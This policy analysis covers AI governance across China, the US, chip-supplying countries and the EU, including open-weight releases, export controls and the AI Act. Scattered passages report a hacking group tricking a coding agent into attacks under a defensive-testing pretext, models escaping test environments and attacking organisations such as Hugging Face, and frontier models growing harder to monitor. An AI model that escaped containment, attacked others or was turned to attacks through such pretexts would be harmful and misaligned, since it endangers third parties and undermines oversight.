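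If Chinese developers do rely on distillation, they will find it hard to overtake the companies whose models they copy. Dangers that only the most capable models pose would then probably appear first in an American laboratory. A Chinese rule on training would mostly affect how soon Chinese developers reproduced those dangers, and whether they handled them any better than the Americans had.

### The weights that Chinese companies publish

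China's policy on releasing models probably matters more at present than its policy on training them. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights soon after launch under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The licence won't deter a criminal gang, though it might deter a company that fears a lawsuit. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it far too big for a home computer, but a gang could rent servers to run it.

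For the joint assessment, testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets versions with the safeguards on. The assessment may therefore overstate the American lead in what an ordinary criminal can use. For some attacks, Kimi K3 could be more useful than a stronger model that refuses to help.

Closed models can also be misused. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations by pretending the work was defensive testing. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic detected the campaign, but Moonshot could not count on detecting a similar one if the hackers ran Kimi K3 on their own servers.

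If Beijing had required Moonshot to keep Kimi K3's weights private until the model could reliably refuse such requests, the requirement would probably have delayed the spread of this hacking ability to every country, including those with no AI laws of their own. Another developer might eventually have published something similar, since American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight models, but the two strongest open-weight models in the joint hacking tests were both Chinese.

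Such a restriction would also hurt smaller countries. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one protection against sudden withdrawals like Anthropic's in June 2026, although they warn that this option is more politically exposed than people often assume. A hospital in Brazil that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. Brazil's government may therefore want Chinese companies to keep publishing weights even if it worries about hackers.

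### Chinese competition as an argument against US regulation

Before the September summit, Trump asked American AI companies not to slow down, so that the United States would stay ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

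The Kimi K3 results give this argument some support. If Congress stopped all frontier training for a year and China did not, Chinese developers who were half a year behind and kept up their pace would pass the American models about halfway through the pause. They might then publish the weights of a model with weak safeguards, and American defenders would have nothing better to use against it. This is a serious objection to a long pause by one country.

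This objection is weaker if Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to learn from during a pause, and their shortage of chips would make it harder to continue on their own. Nobody has shown how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distilling American models, so this reply is uncertain too.

The argument is also weak against rules that delay developers by only a few days or weeks. OpenAI's two-week pause in part of its training in summer 2026 would use up only a small part of a six-month lead. California's requirement to publish a risk plan probably causes a shorter delay than that. A rule that made developers protect their model weights from theft would help the United States stay ahead, because a Chinese spy who copied the weights could close the gap in a day.

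A lead also doesn't protect Americans from their own models. The 2025 espionage campaign was the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale, and the attackers used an American model. OpenAI's agents carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Better models help defenders find and fix flaws, but frontier companies are also the first to create new ways of attacking.

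Stricter Chinese rules probably wouldn't change the administration's mind, because Trump also has objections to regulation that don't depend on China's laws. After the November summit, he said he was open to "reasonable" rules but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). He also opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

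Chinese restraint might have more effect in Congress, where some members already want much stricter limits on AI. In November, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. If China had a similar limit that Americans could verify, opponents of a pause could no longer argue that the United States would be slowing down alone.

Confidence in the American lead can also make cooperation easier. Kyle Chan of Brookings said that Trump's belief that the United States is ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks with China, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But Chan considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

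### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two leaders agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, and the White House fact sheet describe these terms similarly. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

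An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a quick way to persuade Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised a similar case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and thought it unclear how either government would manage this at present. The channel's value will depend on what counts as an incident and who answers the call, neither of which was clear before the leaders met again in November.

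On 11 November Bessent still described the channel as something he hoped to build with China. He also wanted to exchange standards for testing large models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

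VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and neither government has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Its scope is also unclear, because Bessent said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first standard would rule out a drone that selects a single target on its own, but the second might not. The US military probably prefers the second, since it announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

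Frudd also reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but the remarks include no example of either. The two governments also kept competing. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips, and China has been recruiting members for its own World AI Cooperation Organization since July.

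As of 2 December 2026, the September session was the only part of these arrangements known to have happened. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the second round would be on 27 November, but neither government is known to have announced a result. There was no public sign that the incident channel had opened. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so a new trade dispute could interrupt it.

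Even a working incident channel would not change how companies train or release their models. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

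## Can the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines use them as leverage?

Chinese developers are short of compute partly because the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling its most advanced type of machine to China in 2019. The government acted under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Smaller countries' control of chip supplies has therefore affected frontier AI, but in China and at Washington's request. They would find it much harder to use that control against the United States, because they depend on American technology, customers and military protection.

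### The suppliers of one AI chip

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California with American software and sends the designs to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC coats a silicon wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that comes mostly from Japan. An ASML machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, and TSMC washes away part of the photoresist and etches the pattern. After repeating these steps for many layers, TSMC packages the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Most HBM comes from South Korea.

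ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength can print very small features. According to Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a laser produces this light by hitting droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heating them to 220,000°C. Cymer, a Californian firm that ASML owns, builds the light source with the German laser-maker Trumpf. Another German company, Zeiss, is the only maker of the machines' mirrors.

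In the table below, the shares for EUV machines and mirrors come from Dylan. The other shares are common industry estimates, and the replacement times are rough judgements.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share of supply | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | A decade or more |
| EUV mirrors | Zeiss (Germany) | 100% | A decade or more |
| Photoresist | Several Japanese firms | About 90% | One to three years, longer for the best grades |
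| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% | Five years or more at full volume |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | About 80% in 2025 | Two to four years |
| AI chip design | Nvidia and other US firms | Most outside China | Several years, partly because of software |

ASML began investing in EUV in the 1990s, and chipmakers didn't start using it for mass production until around 2019. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, even though it already knew how to make the chips. HBM would be easier to replace because the American company Micron already makes it, but Micron would need years to build enough factories.

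### Weaponised interdependence

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a government can turn a position in a business network into power over other countries. Companies tend to use the same few hubs because this is cheaper or more useful. For example, SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging service for banks, became more valuable with every bank that joined. By 2016 it connected about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank that lost access would have struggled to make international payments.

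A government with authority over a hub can collect information about its users, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect". It can also cut users off, which they call the "chokepoint effect". To do either, it needs suitable laws and agencies as well as a hub on its territory. If several countries control the hubs, they may have to act together.

The Netherlands would probably struggle to use ASML as leverage against the United States, even though nobody can make the best AI chips without the company. ASML needs light sources from Cymer in San Diego, and it makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. If the Dutch government blocked sales to American chipmakers, the US government could block parts for ASML. It could also threaten Dutch trade or security, and the Netherlands would find it hard to match those threats.

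Dylan therefore proposes three conditions for leverage. The leading power must be unable to replace the product easily, it must lose more from a cutoff than the supplier does, and the supplier must be able to survive retaliation long enough for the cutoff to matter. The Netherlands meets the first condition but probably not the other two. Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. South Korea hosts American troops, and its HBM makers sell much of their output to Nvidia. Both countries could badly damage the American AI industry, but they could lose even more themselves.

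### How American law covers machines made abroad

Export law normally applies to goods that leave a country. The US foreign direct product rule also covers certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology or software. In 2020 the US government used a version of it to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this approach to more chipmaking equipment. The Bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its rule covers listed types of equipment going to China, or to certain blacklisted companies, if the equipment meets any of these conditions:

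- It is a direct product of certain American technology or software.
- It comes from a factory whose main equipment is such a product.
- It contains a part, such as a chip, from a factory of that kind.

The last condition is very broad. An etching machine built by a company in Singapore might have no American parts but contain a Taiwanese chip in its control unit. If the Taiwanese factory used even one relevant American tool to make that chip, the US government can claim authority over the whole machine. The Bureau presumes that every chip was made with at least one such tool.

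The rule generally exempts exports from certain countries that can impose their own controls. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) reported that Japan and the Netherlands were expected to announce related controls in exchange for exemptions. An allied government can therefore keep control of its own licensing as long as its decisions are close to what Washington wants.

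### How the Netherlands and Japan came to align

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the American equipment for making them. Chinese chipmakers could still buy equipment from ASML and Japanese companies such as Nikon. The US was especially worried about ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which are older than EUV machines but can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing each wafer several times.

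President Biden raised the issue with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023, and their governments reached an unpublished deal later that month. The Dutch government introduced licensing for ASML's best DUV machines in June. Japan also agreed to align, and its licensing requirement for 23 types of chipmaking equipment took effect in July. The Dutch and Japanese also had some influence on American policy. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* interprets part of the American rules of October 2023 as an attempt to match their restrictions.

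The Dutch controls had little immediate effect because the government gave ASML licences to keep shipping until January 2024. China's share of ASML's DUV immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. American officials complained when they learned how many machines were going to China, and the Dutch government revoked some of the licences in January 2024.

By then the US had also claimed authority over two older ASML models because they contained American parts. American law usually doesn't cover foreign goods with only a small share of American content, but the Commerce Department set the minimum share at zero for these machines. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for Dutch sovereignty, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*. In September 2024 the Dutch government adopted matching rules and took over licensing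 for the machines.

There is some evidence that ASML gave the Dutch leverage in their talks with the US over export controls, a question on which Dylan interviewed former senior officials from both governments. The US restricted its own equipment makers first, and one American official publicly called this a "down payment" on allied support. The Dutch also delayed the controls for months and secured time for ASML to make profitable sales.

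But the American interviewees said both sides had agreed on the timetable in advance. None cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for not imposing the foreign direct product rule sooner. They said the main reason was that the Biden administration wanted to work with allies, and several wished they had moved faster. Officials may play down how worried they were during a negotiation that ended well for them. Even so, the Dutch seem to have influenced the timing and terms of the controls much more than their direction.

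### The effect on Chinese AI

The EUV ban probably mattered most. Without EUV machines, Chinese chipmakers have to expose wafers repeatedly with DUV machines, which costs more and produces fewer working chips. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that Chinese companies might reach the 3-nanometre generation this way, but that it would make no economic sense. ASML has an interest in playing down what its DUV machines can do, but Huawei's output of AI compute is tiny compared with Nvidia's, which supports his view that the method is hard to scale.

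Under the looser DUV controls, Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of the machines between 2024 and early 2026, IO+ reports, and over 300 are now thought to be running in China. Huawei's Ascend AI chips depend on them. An earlier and stricter Dutch policy would probably have left Chinese developers with less compute, so the Dutch government's choices mattered even though it made them under pressure.

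It is less clear how much these controls reduced frontier AI risk. One stated reason for the 2024 American rule was that AI could help people build cyber, chemical or biological weapons. A developer with fewer chips will usually take longer to create a model that can do this. But the controls don't require Moonshot to test a model before publishing its weights, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 despite the chip shortage.

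### Looser chip sales and stricter rules on access

The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell better chips to China while asking its allies for tighter controls. In 2025 it imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet earlier limits, and then reversed the decision. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for the much more powerful H200 with case-by-case review.

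To qualify, Nvidia must show that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers. It can ship China at most half as many of the chips as it ships to US customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. Nvidia also gives the US government a quarter of the proceeds from its permitted sales of advanced chips, according to IO+.

Dutch critics see a double standard, because Congress is considering much tighter limits on ASML. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American controls. If they refused, the United States could enforce its own rules on their companies. The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to China.

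IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable". China provided 33% of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, and ASML's finance chief estimated that a full servicing ban could cut total revenue by 14–15%. A servicing ban could hurt China more than a ban on new sales, because its memory makers have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion. Without maintenance, Chinese factories would produce fewer working chips within 12–18 months.

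Critics of the bill warn that Chinese engineers might learn to copy or repair the machines. Beijing could also restrict raw materials or use its rules against companies that comply with foreign sanctions, so one government could penalize ASML for obeying the other. The Dutch government can refuse to endorse the bill, but it cannot stop Congress from passing it.

On 16 November 2026 the US also moved to restrict the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, as cited by Nikkei Asia (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). American and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia (The Korea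 Times, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence when a data centre anywhere gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure:

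12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, far fewer than a developer would use to train a frontier model. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

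Data centres are expected to check whether Chinese companies own or control their customers, and to give chip suppliers enough information to verify this. Washington could therefore learn much more about who rents American chips, an example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. The rule raises the same legal doubt as the June order against Anthropic, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau itself had supported the bill to give it authority over remote access.

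### When suppliers acted on their own account

In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports to South Korea of photoresists and two other chemicals that chip and display makers need. Japan cited security concerns, but most observers linked the decision to South Korean court rulings ordering Japanese companies to compensate victims of wartime forced labour.

The restrictions alarmed Samsung and SK Hynix but did not stop their factories. Japan kept approving some exports, while South Korean companies found other suppliers and began making more of the chemicals at home. The South Korean government complained to the World Trade Organization and threatened to end an intelligence-sharing agreement. Japanese suppliers of hydrogen fluoride, one of the three chemicals, lost much of their Korean business.

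Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, after a new South Korean president proposed compensating the victims through a Korean foundation. He probably made the proposal more because he wanted better relations with Japan than because South Korea was short of chemicals, since the country had already coped for almost four years. The case also shows that a supplier with a large market share can have less power than its share suggests if its customers can find substitutes.

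In September 2025, Taiwan tried to use chip exports as leverage against South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and wanted to move it out of Pretoria. Taiwan announced that exports to South Africa of 47 chip-related products would need prior approval. South Africa pointed out that it supplies palladium, which the chip industry needs. Taiwan suspended the measure two days later, before it took effect, because South Africa had asked for talks.

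Taiwan's threat apparently helped get South Africa to negotiate, a better result than Japan got from its 2019 restrictions. But Taiwan asked for little, and South Africa does not protect it militarily. A threat to withhold Nvidia's chips until OpenAI stopped a training run would demand much more, and would be aimed at the country Taiwan relies on for military support.

There is no well-known case of a chip-supplying country making such a threat against the US over AI safety. A Dutch or South Korean official may have raised the idea privately, but a warning that changed nothing would not count as successful leverage.

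### Insurance, restraint or neither

Some analysts think supplier countries should use their position to protect their access to American AI. Winter-Levy (2026) argues in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that this would be especially valuable if American models pulled far ahead and Washington restricted them. The US might be reluctant to cut off a country that supplied an essential part. Leicht also recommends building economic and foreign policy around a bottleneck in *a roadmap for ai middle powers*. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj describes a proposal for several suppliers to pool their leverage to bargain for access.

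In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's models for every foreign country, including the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Supplying the chip industry evidently did not automatically exempt a country from the restrictions. But the US government soon lifted the order, and the chip-supplying countries might have pressed harder if it had continued.

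Access to American models is still a more realistic goal for a supplier country than a slowdown, because American companies want to sell their models abroad and would probably support the request. Slowing down would require those companies to give up revenue and possibly their lead over China. The US government would have much stronger reasons to resist that demand, and even if it gave in at first, it could start funding replacements for the supplier's products.

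A ban on new EUV machines would also be slow to affect AI development. ASML produces about 70 a year, and a ban would not shut down the machines TSMC already has. Developers could keep training on existing chips, though their compute would grow more slowly. Halting TSMC's chip exports or South Korea's HBM exports would cause shortages much sooner, but it would also hurt the supplier's economy immediately. Proposals for a joint embargo aim to share that economic cost, but each member would still have to trust the others not to give in.

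Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their supplies as leverage at all, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. This is a strong argument against threatening a cutoff, but a weaker one against asking for something when Washington needs help. The US wanted Dutch cooperation in 2023 and wants more of it now, so the Dutch could ask for a safety commitment in return, such as access to American test results on dangerous models.

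Washington would probably agree to a request only if agreeing harmed its interests less than imposing the foreign direct product rule on ASML. Such coercion strains alliances and gives foreign companies a reason to design products without American parts. Washington might therefore accept a small, specific request, though it would reject a demand to stop training.

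## Can the rules of a foreign market change how frontier models are built?

The European Union can set rules for OpenAI without bargaining with Washington, by making them a condition of selling to about 450 million people. OpenAI then has to comply, leave, or offer Europeans a different product. Another American developer, Anthropic, has already changed the text its new models produce worldwide because of EU law. But there is no public evidence yet that EU law has changed how anyone trains a frontier model.

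### When companies spread a government's rules

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 and published a book about it in 2020. She argued that companies will spread a government's rules abroad when five conditions hold:

- The market is too big for companies to give up.
- The government has the expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules.
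- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a company that follows them usually satisfies other governments too.
- The rules apply to sales to local consumers, who stay where they are, and not to something mobile such as capital.
- Following one standard everywhere costs a company less than keeping several. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

The EU has an advantage over a country that only hosts data centres, because a developer can move a training run from Abu Dhabi to Texas but not its European customers. The EU market is large, and its AI rules are among the strictest. It is less clear whether the European Commission, the EU's executive, will enforce them firmly, and whether developers will find it cheaper to build one model for all markets than a separate one for Europe.

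### The company's two comparisons

A developer facing a new foreign rule can first compare its profit from that market with the cost of complying, and should leave if the profit is smaller. If it stays, it can either build a separate version for that market or comply everywhere, whichever costs less.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer has revenue of $20 billion a year and keeps 30% of it after paying to serve its customers. Complying everywhere would cost $300 million a year, including any sales lost because the product gets worse. A separate version would cost $500 million.

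| | Market worth 20% of revenue | Market worth 1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the market | $4 billion | $200 million |
| Profit before compliance | $1.2 billion | $60 million |
| Cost of complying everywhere | $300 million | $300 million |
| Cost of a separate version | $500 million | $500 million |
| Most profitable choice | Comply everywhere | Leave |

With these costs, a market must provide more than 5% of the developer's revenue before staying is worthwhile:

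$300 million ÷ (0.30 × $20 billion) = 5%

Now suppose the rule requires only reports and labels, so a separate version costs $10 million. The developer would stay in both markets, because even the small one brings in $60 million, but it would comply only where the rule applies. A rule that is cheap to follow can therefore work in a small market without changing what the developer sells elsewhere.

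Real developers may accept losses for years to gain customers, so current profit is only a rough guide. They can also delay a product in one market without leaving it. In *The EU AI Act*, the law firm Slaughter and May expects that EU rules could prevent or delay some releases to European customers. A developer that delays a release loses some European sales but can still train the model as planned.

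### What the AI Act and its Code require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A developer can try to rebut this presumption. The threshold may miss a dangerous small model distilled from a large one because, as Slaughter and May notes, the Commission's guidelines don't count the large model's training compute towards the small one's total.

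The developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce its systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

These duties also apply to open-weight models with systemic risk. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and they can learn this before training ends.

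The Act leaves most of the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Several of the Code's measures concern training. Signatories agree to run lighter evaluations at set points during development. If a risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it to an acceptable level before going further, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). One way is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Signatories must also protect unreleased parameters from thieves and insiders, and send the AI Office a report on each model's safety and security.

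These measures could slow a training run, but they don't limit a model's abilities or require the Commission's approval before training begins. Each developer also decides how much risk is acceptable, a weakness the Code shares with California's law. A cautious company might stop training once a model could help someone make a nerve agent, while a bolder one might continue and rely on filters.

The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral as signatories of the Code. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still follow the Act and show compliance in another way. Signing does not guarantee protection, because under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

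### Powers, fines and the first enforcement steps

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Commission can now demand documents from a developer and run its own evaluation of a model. It can also order the developer to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. These powers are rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that, among twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, eleven had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office could act on its findings.

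The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of just over $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum would be about:

0.03 × $400 billion = $12 billion

That is thousands of times California's maximum penalty per violation, but a large fine may not deter a company that doesn't expect to pay it. The hypothetical developer above would face a maximum fine of $600 million and could save $300 million a year by ignoring the rules. If it thought the chance of a full fine was below 50% a year, breaking the law would look cheaper than complying. An order to withdraw its models would be a stronger threat, because the developer would lose up to $1.2 billion a year in profit.

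The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm, which represents AI developers in the EU, dealt with the requests directly.

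The European Commission sent requests about security, outside evaluations, and how companies monitor models after release to all the main AI companies, and all of them replied, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, in DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The Commission also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

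According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November about models that had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. It asked how many incidents had happened, which ones affected Europe, which models caused them, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor.

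Both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A reporting duty can't reveal incidents that the developer hasn't noticed.

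Virkkunen described investigations as a possible next step after the Commission's questions, although some news outlets called the questions themselves an investigation. As of 2 December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had fined a frontier developer or ordered one to change a model.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers models in testing, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

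This interpretation would let the Commission act after an escape but would not let it require better containment beforehand. The gap matters most for a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI, for example, shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and could argue that the Act does not cover a model it has never sold in Europe. The Code applies to a model's whole life cycle, but a court may not accept that a voluntary code extends the law to a model that stays off the market.

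### Can a developer comply only in Europe?

Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing views on whether the EU's AI rules will spread through companies' choices. In one, Christoph (2026) contrasts the AI Act with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Many companies rebuilt their data storage and consent systems to comply with the GDPR, and then had little reason to keep weaker systems elsewhere. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the extra risk assessments and disclosures, which costs little because the developer has already paid for the model.

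Christoph makes a partial exception for frontier models. Reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model itself, and EU rules could influence those changes if the Commission specified them early enough.

Iradukunda argued in 2025 that a company that signs the Code would follow it everywhere, because the Code's safety measures already apply to the model and customising a model for each market is expensive. Slaughter and May adds that running different models in different regions often takes too much compute.

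Each argument fits some of the measures better than others. The judgements below assume the developer sells in Europe and wants to limit its compliance to that market.

| Measure | Can the developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Documents and reports for the AI Office | Yes, cheaply |
| Filters that block dangerous requests | Yes, though running two systems adds cost |
| Delayed or limited access | Yes, by restricting European accounts |
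| Filtering the training data | No, unless it trains a second model |
| Protecting the parameters from theft | No, because a thief could use a copy from any data centre |
| Evaluations during training | Largely no, because the developer learns the results for every market |

Christoph is therefore probably right about most of the paperwork, and Iradukunda about data filtering and security. Filters that run alongside a model fit Iradukunda's argument less well. Anthropic added one after the Fable jailbreak without replacing the model, and a developer could switch on a similar filter for Europeans only. It could also train the basic model once and give Europeans a version with extra safety training, which would cost much less than training two models from scratch.

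The measures that spread most easily beyond the EU may also change developers' behavior least. Anthropic would want to protect its models' parameters from Chinese spies even if the EU had no AI law. The Code has an effect here only if it makes Anthropic protect them better than it otherwise would.

### What developers have changed

The best-documented change is Anthropic's text watermark. A language model writes by choosing among likely next words, partly at random. Anthropic replaces the random number used for this choice with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding words. Readers can't see the difference, but someone with the key can check whether a passage fits the resulting pattern. The method works poorly on short or heavily edited passages.

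In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic attributes the watermark to the AI Act's rules on marking AI-generated content. The watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic does not "yet have a durable way to scope it by region". It already covers text from Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

This is a Brussels effect, since a reader in Kenya now gets watermarked text because of a law passed in Europe. Artificial Lawyer's *Anthropic Will Embed Watermarks in AI Outputs* (2026) compares it to some companies' global adoption of GDPR standards. The effect may not last, because Anthropic is still looking at ways to limit the watermark by region. The watermark also does little about frontier AI risk. It changes how the trained model picks words, but would not stop the model from explaining how to attack a power grid.

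The incident reports that OpenAI and Anthropic sent to the AI Office are a smaller change. Without the Act, the companies would have had no legal duty to send them there, but California's law might have made them collect much of the same information. Neither law requires companies to report near misses, according to a comparison by Gomez and colleagues that Schwab and colleagues cite.

It is harder to credit the EU with the safety plans that developers now publish. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had such plans before the Code existed, and SB 53 took effect only months after they signed the Code. Any improvements since then could be due to the EU's rules, SB 53, competition, or the companies' own worries.

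Outside evaluation may provide better evidence of an EU effect. Virkkunen says the Act requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, while SB 53 does not require outside testing. If the answers to the August requests show that a developer hired an evaluator only because of the Act, then the Act clearly changed that developer's conduct. The Commission was still analysing those answers in November.

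Slaughter and May calls the overall evidence for a Brussels effect in AI "mixed". The London think tank Chatham House goes further and says the effect "has yet to materialize in AI". The watermark is now a counterexample, but Chatham House's claim still holds for training, at least on the public evidence.

### Would the United States let the EU enforce its rules?

The policy analyst Anton Leicht believes the EU's opportunity has largely passed. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that rules like the GDPR succeeded because they drew little political attention at first. Officials settled the details, companies built systems to comply, and by the time politicians objected, the rules were hard to undo. AI is already a major political issue, so he expects the US to intervene much earlier. If the Code became a real burden, a frontier developer could ask the White House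 for help, and the EU would have to weigh the risk of retaliation.

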